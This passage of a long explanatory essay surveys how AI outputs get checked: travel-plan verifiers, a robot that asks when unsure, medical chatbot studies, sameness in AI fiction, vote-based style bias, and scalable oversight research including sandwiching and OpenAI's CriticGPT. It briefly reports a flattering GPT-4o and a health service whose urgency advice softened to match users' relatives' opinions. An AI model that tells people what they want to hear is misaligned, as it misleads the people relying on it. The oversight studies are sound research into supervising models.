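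With this method, Gundawar and colleagues raised GPT-4o's pass rate on TravelPlanner from 8.3% to 23.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4% to 25.0%. On a set of calendar problems, GPT-4o improved from 56.1% to 83.3%. They used the benchmarks' own scoring code as checkers, so any plan the checkers approved would count as correct. The figures therefore measure how often a model finds an acceptable plan within ten rounds. In about three quarters of the TravelPlanner cases, the models didn't find one, and the user would have to plan the trip some other way, which is still better than setting off with a plan that doesn't work.

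The checker has to be reliable, and a model checking its own plans may not be. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It solved 40 of 100 problems on the first attempt. When a separate program returned the faulty plans with feedback, the number rose to 88. When GPT-4 itself judged plans, it rejected only one of 55 valid ones but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a plan was valid.

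GPT-4 is an old model, and the claim that language models can't plan on their own seems too strong now that GPT-5.6 produces workable timetables for most trips. However, GPT-5.6 had a tool for calculating travel times, so it did not have to estimate them itself. Separate checkers are still useful as long as some plans are wrong.

A more serious objection is that few real plans can be written as formal constraints. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, points out that when a model translates requests for a separate planning program, people can phrase them however they like, but the program still handles only the kinds of constraint its developers anticipated. The paper also says that benchmarks like TravelPlanner take travel times from a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route. *TripScore* (2025) similarly criticizes planning programs for handling vague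 wishes badly, although they do well with rigid rules.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish checkers for correctness, which have to be reliable, from checkers for style and preferences, which can themselves be language models but offer no guarantee. They acknowledge that somebody has to write the checkers, though models can help. After small corrections, the checkers GPT-4-Turbo wrote for the benchmarks worked as well as the existing ones. However, GPT-4-Turbo had access to a description of the task and the data, whereas a person planning a trip rarely has a complete list of what could go wrong.

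*Trip+* (2026) goes further towards checking pace and taste. A model given a profile of the traveller goes through the plan minute by minute and scores fatigue, time pressure and how well the trip matches the traveller's preferences. Such a check might flag Marta's Sunday as exhausting, but the result depends on the profile and on how well the model can predict what a particular person would find tiring.

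The objection limits what the checkers can guarantee, but partial checks are still useful. In the invented itinerary, they find two faults that would have made Marta and her father miss the boat trip and the museum, and running the checkers takes her no time. She still has to decide whether the castle is a good idea, which would be easy if the plan mentioned the steps.

### A robot that asks when it is unsure

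A system can ask what the user wants instead of guessing. But a system that asks about everything saves the user little work, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents such a rule for robots, called KnowNo. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

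In KnowNo, a language model lists four possible actions for a robot, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then scores each option by the probability it assigns to that option being the right answer, which is different from confidence stated in words. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks the user to choose.

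The threshold comes from example situations in which the right action is known. Suppose there are 19 examples and the robot should succeed 80% of the time. For each example, take the score that the model gave to the right action, sort the 19 scores, and use the fourth lowest as the threshold. In a new situation of the same kind, the right action's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places among the others. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest four. The right action therefore remains among the options with a probability of

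16/20 = 80%

Suppose this puts the threshold at 0.25. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and that option scored 0.95, the robot would go ahead. For N examples and an acceptable failure rate ε, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where

k = N + 1 − ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and set a slightly more cautious threshold, to allow for the chance that a particular set of examples is unrepresentative.

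In a test in an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable action 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. The rate was 62% when the robot never asked for help. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes chose an acceptable action but failed to carry it out.

The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the text given to the model correctly describes the objects, and that the user answers the question correctly. It also assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the examples, so a robot whose threshold was set in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. Because the guarantee is an average, a robot could succeed 85% of the time overall and still fail on most of the dangerous instructions.

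The guarantee holds even with a worse model, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, the system chose acceptable actions at about the same rate but needed help in 86% of cases. The success rate therefore means little unless readers also know how often the robot asks for help.

This method would be hard to apply in full to a trip. The researchers labelled 400 examples in one and a half to four hours, but nobody has 400 past trips for which Marta could say what the right plan would have been. A trip also involves many more choices than five options can cover. A model can still ask whether her father has trouble with stairs, but there is no guarantee that it will ask about everything that matters.

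### People with symptoms and a chatbot

KnowNo can ask the user to choose from a list of options because the user knows which bowl they meant. Someone with a severe headache can answer questions about the headache, but usually can't choose the right diagnosis from a list.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study so far of how the public uses language models for medical decisions. Researchers led by the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example whether to go to hospital. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each participant either to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control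 group that could use any source.

The models identified the right condition in 94.9% of the situations when researchers tested them alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that these people did no better than those using more traditional methods. The Oxford announcement is more negative, with a subheading that calls chatbots "less helpful than search engines". The control group could choose their sources, so the study compared chatbots with whatever people would otherwise use, which is arguably more useful than a comparison with search engines alone.

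To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). Even a good answer could leave users unable to choose between the options it gave. Briefly's *AI chatbots pose 'dangerous' risk when giving medical advice, study suggests* quotes one of the researchers as saying that when a model listed three possible conditions, people had to guess which one fitted.

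A simple calculation shows how a model that is nearly always right alone can be of so little help. A user gets the right condition if they mention the important symptoms, the model then includes the right condition in its answer, and they pick it from the conditions listed. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.55. Then the user succeeds in

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 35%

of cases. These numbers are invented, and in reality a user might also succeed by luck or prior knowledge. In this example, a model that never missed the right condition would raise the result only to about 39%. Getting every user to mention the important symptoms would raise it to about 50%.

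Doctors find out much of what they know about a patient by asking questions, rather than leaving the patient to decide which symptoms to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient agreed with the final diagnosis. A test that gives a model a complete written case leaves out the questioning, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model will do with a patient who types one sentence.

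Users also have trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The doctors found clear differences between the models in accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The groups were small, and the laypeople averaged about 25 years old, so the result may not hold for older patients. But it is consistent with the result for the engineering students, who accepted most of the wrong answers in their own subject.

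The Oxford participants worked from written descriptions. Someone who is actually ill can notice new symptoms and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or in pain. The study therefore gives a fair idea of where such conversations fail, but not a precise failure rate for real patients. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Newer products can still fail at judging urgency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, in which the service recommended an examination within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent if the user mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. This effect was large but imprecisely estimated, with an odds ratio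 of 11.7 and a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. The fault here lies with the service, because its advice changed in response to opinions that had no medical basis.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 802 US adults used a chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. Some used an agent that followed a fixed procedure of asking about their situation, giving relevant information, and helping them list questions for the clinician. The others used the same model with minimal instructions. Both versions were safe by the study's measures, and people benefited more from the one with the fixed procedure. This supports the idea that a chatbot should ask for the information it needs instead of waiting for the user to provide it.

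Google's study, however, differs from the Oxford study in more than its newer models. Google was testing its own product, and Tan and colleagues leave the effects on the appointment and on people's health to future studies. Their participants were also preparing to see a clinician, who could correct the chatbot's mistakes, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide whether to see one.

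## Stories and other creative writing

Someone who is told that a museum is open can find out by going there, but no later event settles whether a story is good. Anyone can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines and spells the recipient's name correctly, but a dull sonnet can pass both checks. Beyond that, somebody has to read it and decide whether they like it. Readers with different tastes will disagree, so checking the work depends on whose judgement counts. Even an excellent judge who reads only one story can't tell how closely it resembles the stories the same model writes for everyone else.

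### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people to compare passages by human writers and by models without telling them which was which. The writers were 28 people from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts. They imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. They had as much time as they wanted and earned $75 per passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

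For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its description.

The 28 writers judged the results, though never their own work, and so did 516 college-educated general readers. For some pairs they chose the better-written passage. For others they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer imitation. The table shows how often they picked the model's passage:

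| Model's passage preferred for | Trained writers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, model with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Style, model with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For example, the trained writers' ratio for style after fine-tuning is 8.16. This is the odds of choosing the model's passage (0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.8) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35), so it is the square of a preference of not quite three to one. The percentages for models given only instructions come from converting the published ratios using the same relationship.

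Before fine-tuning, the trained writers clearly preferred the human passages on quality, while the general readers slightly preferred the models' passages. After fine-tuning, the trained writers preferred the models' passages, though only modestly on quality. Fine-tuning also removed many signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

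The human passages were imitations, so the study doesn't show that anyone prefers a model's writing to Margaret Atwood's own. The fine-tuned model had learned from an author's complete works, whereas the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before. The study included only 30 fine-tuned passages, each compared with three human ones. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot. The models date from 2024, but Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI text, close to the general readers' result.

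Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that the trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' motives and particular images, and quoted the lines they meant. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. The judge overlooked that these sentences made the passage a good imitation, but disliking them is a sensible reason not to want to read it.

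The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 on quality before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. This shows that the trained writers share a standard, but they learned it in similar programmes, so it may not be right for everybody. They also weren't always sure they had applied it. When the researchers told 21 of them which passages came from a model, one admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

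### Sameness that one reader cannot see

Readers can like a story that closely resembles many others. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found an early sign of this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

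Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable they seemed. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program calculates from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The increase was modest, at about a tenth of the range found among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the ideas while readers get a narrower choice.

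Writers with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than writers without access rated theirs, so they seem not to have noticed the improvement. They couldn't have noticed how similar their stories were, because they didn't see each other's.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses are much more alike when models do all the writing. The researchers collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real use. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

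The numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests. In the current version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism and no longer treat the unrelated responses as a matched baseline.

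Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the paper's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time supposedly gave two main answers, a river and a weaver. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of responses used a river, and the rest used many different images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The correction matters in practice because users can get the unusual answers by asking for them, and changing the prompt did make the responses more varied.

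Thennal and Hatzel (2026) compared models' stories with people's in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, along with popular stories of 200 to 300 words that people had posted in reply, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Judges read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a model and the choice was between a person's story and a different model's, human judges chose the model's 91% of the time. Even when the first story was by a person, they chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, although this figure comes from only 11 comparisons. Automatic judges found the same pattern in much larger samples.

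If models write something close to the average story, that would explain why a person's story resembles a model's more than it resembles another person's. Suppose stories are points scattered around a centre, and their average squared distance from the centre is s. The average squared distance between two of these points is then 2s, but between a story at the centre and the other points it is only s. A story at the centre suits the prompt and has something in common with what most people would have written, so nothing about it looks wrong.

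The study compares one model with many people, which is a limitation because one person writing two stories for the same prompt would probably repeat themselves too. But stories from different models also resembled each other. And when many people use the same model, its stories replace ones that many different people would have written.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories written by four models from different developers contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included characters' names, places and professions. These words were much rarer in the public data used for the later training of one of the models, OLMo 3, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%) contained any of them. The researchers had expected to find the cause in the training data. They now suspect that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, and so fall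 back on a few safe choices, but they have not tested this.

Someone who asks for one story and gets one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias has no reason to complain, because repetition is only visible across several stories. If 30 pupils each ask for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers use a river, the teacher will read about 24 river metaphors, though each pupil has seen only one answer. A user can find some of this repetition by making the same request five times in separate conversations, which takes a few minutes, but this doesn't show what the model has written for other people.

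Asking a model for something different may not help much with whole stories. Thennal and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories for a prompt and told them to write one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much more like each other than like the human ones. This is compatible with the result on metaphors, since a better prompt can add variety but still add less than a crowd of human writers would.

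### What quick votes reward

Stories have no answer key, so developers rely heavily on asking people which of two responses they prefer. Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, often called arenas, use the same method. People vote quickly there, and a long response with headings and bold text may look better to them before they have read it properly.

To estimate how much style matters, analysts add it to the formula for the ranking:

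log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means features a program can count, such as length, and γ measures how strongly they are associated with winning. A ranking by strength alone estimates what people would choose if all responses had the same style. Length was the most influential feature when Chatbot Arena used this method, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024).

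The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 models and considered many features at once. A response's odds of winning were 11.0% higher if it used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival (a typical difference between the two). The same difference in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and in variety of vocabulary by 16.8%. These advantages are small in a single vote, since odds 11% above even mean winning about 52.6% of the time. But removing them moved 36 of the models by at least ten places in the ranking.

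In a simpler analysis of writing requests, bold text, headings and emoji were each associated with winning. These requests were identified by keywords and probably include many letters and work documents, where headings are more useful than in a short story.

These results don't prove that voters are superficial, since stronger models may also organise their answers better, and a longer answer may be more complete. Extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among short answers and 6.3% among long ones, as one would expect if voters mainly dislike answers that leave things out. The advantage of bold text was much smaller when people voted after several rounds of conversation (3.1% instead of 15.8%). Perhaps they had read more carefully by then, but people who continue a conversation may differ in other ways. To settle the question, someone would have to vary the formatting without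 changing the words.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that removing style did not make the ranking agree better with benchmarks of ability. This is weak evidence either way about fiction, because those benchmarks test subjects such as science, mathematics and programming.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller arena with ten models, those that wrote longer answers tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was still 0.72 after the ranking was adjusted for style, so the longer answers may also have been better in other ways.

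Reward models can learn the same preferences. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that length was the main style factor for these models too, but training them at a larger scale gradually reduced the bias. Learning from votes therefore does not inevitably produce a preference for length.

There is less evidence on tone. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and points out that great characters and endings are often none of these things. The flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that users' approval can make a model more agreeable, but that case concerned its conversations with users, not its fiction.

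Even raters with excellent taste could make a model's stories more alike. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a hopeful ending and 40% a bleak one. A reward model trained on their choices gives hopeful endings the higher score, and a model trained only to maximize that score will write a hopeful ending every time. The 40% then get the ending they like less unless they ask for a bleak one. In practice, training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier version, which weakens this effect. Thennal and Hatzel found some support for the idea in three versions of a small OLMo model. The version trained only on example responses repeated its own plots less than the two that also had preference training or reinforcement learning.

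Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when people disagreed or when the responses were about equally good. Part of this effect is statistical, because even a good predictor will have trouble ranking responses with similar average ratings. The finding still matters for creative writing, where many good responses differ mainly in which readers like them.

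### Whether the user is the only judge who matters

A reasonable objection is that people who ask for a story are the proper judges of it. If they enjoy it, they have what they wanted, and a professor's low opinion doesn't make it worse for them. The general readers' lack of agreement with one another supports this view, because a checker with one reader's taste would often be wrong about another's. On this view, creative writing is one of the easiest things to check, because the person who asked for it only has to read it.

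This works well for a poem. Suppose Tom asks a model for a birthday poem for his friend Aisha. He can read it in a minute, and he knows which jokes she likes and whether the line about her cycling accident would upset her. A trained poet would know more about metre but wouldn't know about the accident. If the poem is only decent, little is lost, and Tom can ask for another.

But the poem is for Aisha, so Tom is predicting what someone else will enjoy. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment weren't very good at this, since their own ratings missed an improvement that other readers noticed. If two other friends also ask a model for a poem, Aisha may hear three that compare her life to a river, and she would notice before Tom does. She may also care whether Tom wrote the poem himself, and he can't find out whether she does by rereading it. Tom doesn't need an expert for any of this. He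 could address most of these problems by adding a memory that only he and Aisha share.

A novel submitted to a publisher has to satisfy more people than its author. An editor has to think it's good, and readers have to want it more than other books. General readers may well like what a model writes, so a publisher who cares only about sales can't rely only on trained writers' judgment. However, a publisher sees hundreds of manuscripts and can notice if many of them have the same plot, while each author sees only their own. An author who wants to know how unusual their book is therefore needs the opinion of someone who reads a lot of similar fiction.

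Checking text is also slow compared with generating it. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that a model can produce 100,000 words of raw text for about $3, or for a median of $81 including fine-tuning on one author's work. These figures exclude the considerable work of turning the text into a coherent novel. Reading 100,000 words once, at 250 words per minute, takes nearly seven hours. Some people evidently skip this step, since Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novel that went on sale still containing an AI prompt for a passage in another writer's style.

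Publishers may also care where a text came from, however good it is. In October 2026, the Quebec publisher Boréal cut ties with the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, saying it had confirmed that he used AI to write his debut novel. The book had been acclaimed and was due for translation in more than 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). The novel lost its place on the shortlist for the Goncourt, a major French literary prize, after an AI detector reported a "100% probability" that a computer had generated text in it. Glorieux-Stryckman (2026) reports in *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use* that Boréal won't reprint the book or publish others by him.

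Boréal based its decision on traces of AI use in the hidden data of some draft files, and it doesn't know how much of the novel AI wrote. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well models write novels, but it does show that people can admire a book and still reject it when they learn how the author produced it. They could not have discovered the AI use by reading alone. A detector's result is also weak evidence that AI did or didn't write a text, since Pangram missed nearly all of the fine-tuned passages. Only the author knows how much a model contributed, and the author can tell the publisher before signing a contract.

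## Helping people check work they could not do themselves

The yoga teacher cannot read her website's code, and a patient usually cannot judge a diagnosis. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise models on tasks they could not judge unaided. The help usually comes from another model. Most of these methods assume that checking work is easier than doing it, so that with some help people can judge work they could not have produced.

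### Whether checking is easier than doing

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, defended the assumption that work is easier to check than to do. Spectators can see who is winning a match without being able to play well, and people can choose a smartphone they could never build. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. A completed sudoku takes little time to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every large sudoku quickly, and Leike, like most computer scientists, believes none exists.

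Leike's main example is code. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a developer can try that input. Leike grants some exceptions. Signing your name, for instance, is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and Leike doubts that anyone has a good way to judge economic policy.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), AI safety researcher John Wentworth rejects the view that checking is generally easy. He attributes this view to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Wentworth considers household objects, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator, and expects that research into any of them would usually reveal serious flaws that make the owner's life worse and would be worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have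 little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects flaws to go unnoticed in the same way when people hand difficult research to AI, since they won't know what to look for.

Wentworth hasn't counted how many household goods have such flaws, and says that testing the claim would take a lot of work. A commenter on the post reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever design. The commenter also points out that a buyer has little time to choose. A flawed water bottle may still be a good purchase, because making a better one would take days.

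Leike and Wentworth are partly talking about different tasks. One example, such as two overlapping bookings that a program fails to detect, is enough to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out. Confirming that there is no serious flaw requires ruling out everything that could be wrong. An assistant that points out flaws therefore makes it much easier to reject bad work, but to accept the rest, people have to trust that the assistant found everything important. Leike calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem.

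### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

To test whether help works, researchers need tasks that participants can't do well but someone else can mark. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model has more knowledge than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants try to get good results from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

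Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they needed no experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Participants could ask an Anthropic chat model anything they liked. The model often made mistakes, and participants knew they could not rely on it.

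| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people working alone. On MMLU, they said they asked for individual facts before asking about the whole question, or cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. On QuALITY, they said they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for that quotation.

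The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This makes sense for a study of people who need help, but it removes the people whom the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have shown them which methods worked. They barely improved, but in practice people would not have an answer key.

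Using the model also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their actual score of 75.4%. The group's combined vote had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less impressive explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Together they would then score higher than either people or the model alone, even if nobody ever caught a mistake by questioning the model.

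A rough calculation shows how well this fits. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their score alone is then

k + (1 − k)/4

which equals 57.2% if k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answers to the other questions, and it gets 57.2% of those right, their score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

and the participants actually scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. This is only a rough guide, since the model may have done better in conversation than with a simple prompt. But Recchia and colleagues also think the explanation doesn't fit QuALITY, because participants didn't have time to read the story and so knew few of the answers to begin with. Looking up the model's quotations was real checking.

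In the original transcripts for MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. If questioning the model had caused the gains, one might expect the opposite. However, people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. The transcripts therefore give little support to the idea that questioning the model caused the gains, but they don't show that it was useless.

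The distinction matters more as models improve. Suppose a new model gets 95% of the questions right and people still know 43% of the answers. People still catch the model's errors only on questions they could have answered themselves, and they approve whatever it says on the rest. Yet their joint score rises to about 97%, which could be mistaken for excellent supervision.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who used it were right only 69% of the time. Others, who also saw arguments the model had written for each option, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

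In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK had much more time to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw an answer by GPT-4, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

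People were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, which is not a significant difference. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research, at 20 minutes per question, and did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, which would have scored 75%.

The research even made people more confident in the wrong answers. One participant found nothing that contradicted the answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

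Some increase is reasonable for a person who searches and finds no contradiction. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should then be

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

confident. But for the 40% of wrong answers that research exposes, confidence should drop to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%, whereas in the experiment it rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Misleading sources could be another cause, since there were only 12 wrong answers and GPT-4 may have failed on questions where the obvious sources point the wrong way.

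The research had some use, because people gained more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The list of questions also wasn't very good. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions on the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and many would have taken a long time to research. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to simple methods and are little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as having two models debate in front of a judge. Still, any such method should have to beat simply accepting the model's answer, which the method in Bowman's experiment did but the methods in these experiments did not.

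### A critic that looks for bugs

A developer can train a second model to find errors and explain them, instead of leaving people to question the first model themselves. OpenAI did this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. OpenAI meant it to help the contractors whose ratings the company uses in RLHF.

In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a user wants a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with those characters. CriticGPT points out that a similarly named folder would also pass, so the function would open a file in "/safedir-private". A reviewer who has not thought of this can confirm it in a minute.

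A developer who wants to train such a critic has to know which critiques are right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this by having contractors plant the errors. A contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They had to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program and could easily tell which had found the bug. OpenAI used these comparisons to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

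CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues read the reviews and found that the humans made fewer comments than the critic models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. Better reviewers might have caught more bugs, but these were the people whose ratings OpenAI relied on.

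Tests on planted bugs also favor CriticGPT, since it was trained mostly on them. McAleese and colleagues therefore tested it on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and a contractor had caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these errors in 63% of comparisons. The paper's abstract says humans wrote the competing critiques, but OpenAI's announcement says ChatGPT did.

Neither test includes the errors that matter most, those that a model makes and nobody notices. There is some evidence on these from CriticGPT, which found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated as flawless, even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

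CriticGPT also invented bugs, and contractors who read about an invented bug sometimes rated the program wrongly as a result. OpenAI could adjust how eagerly it looked for problems. The software generated several critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

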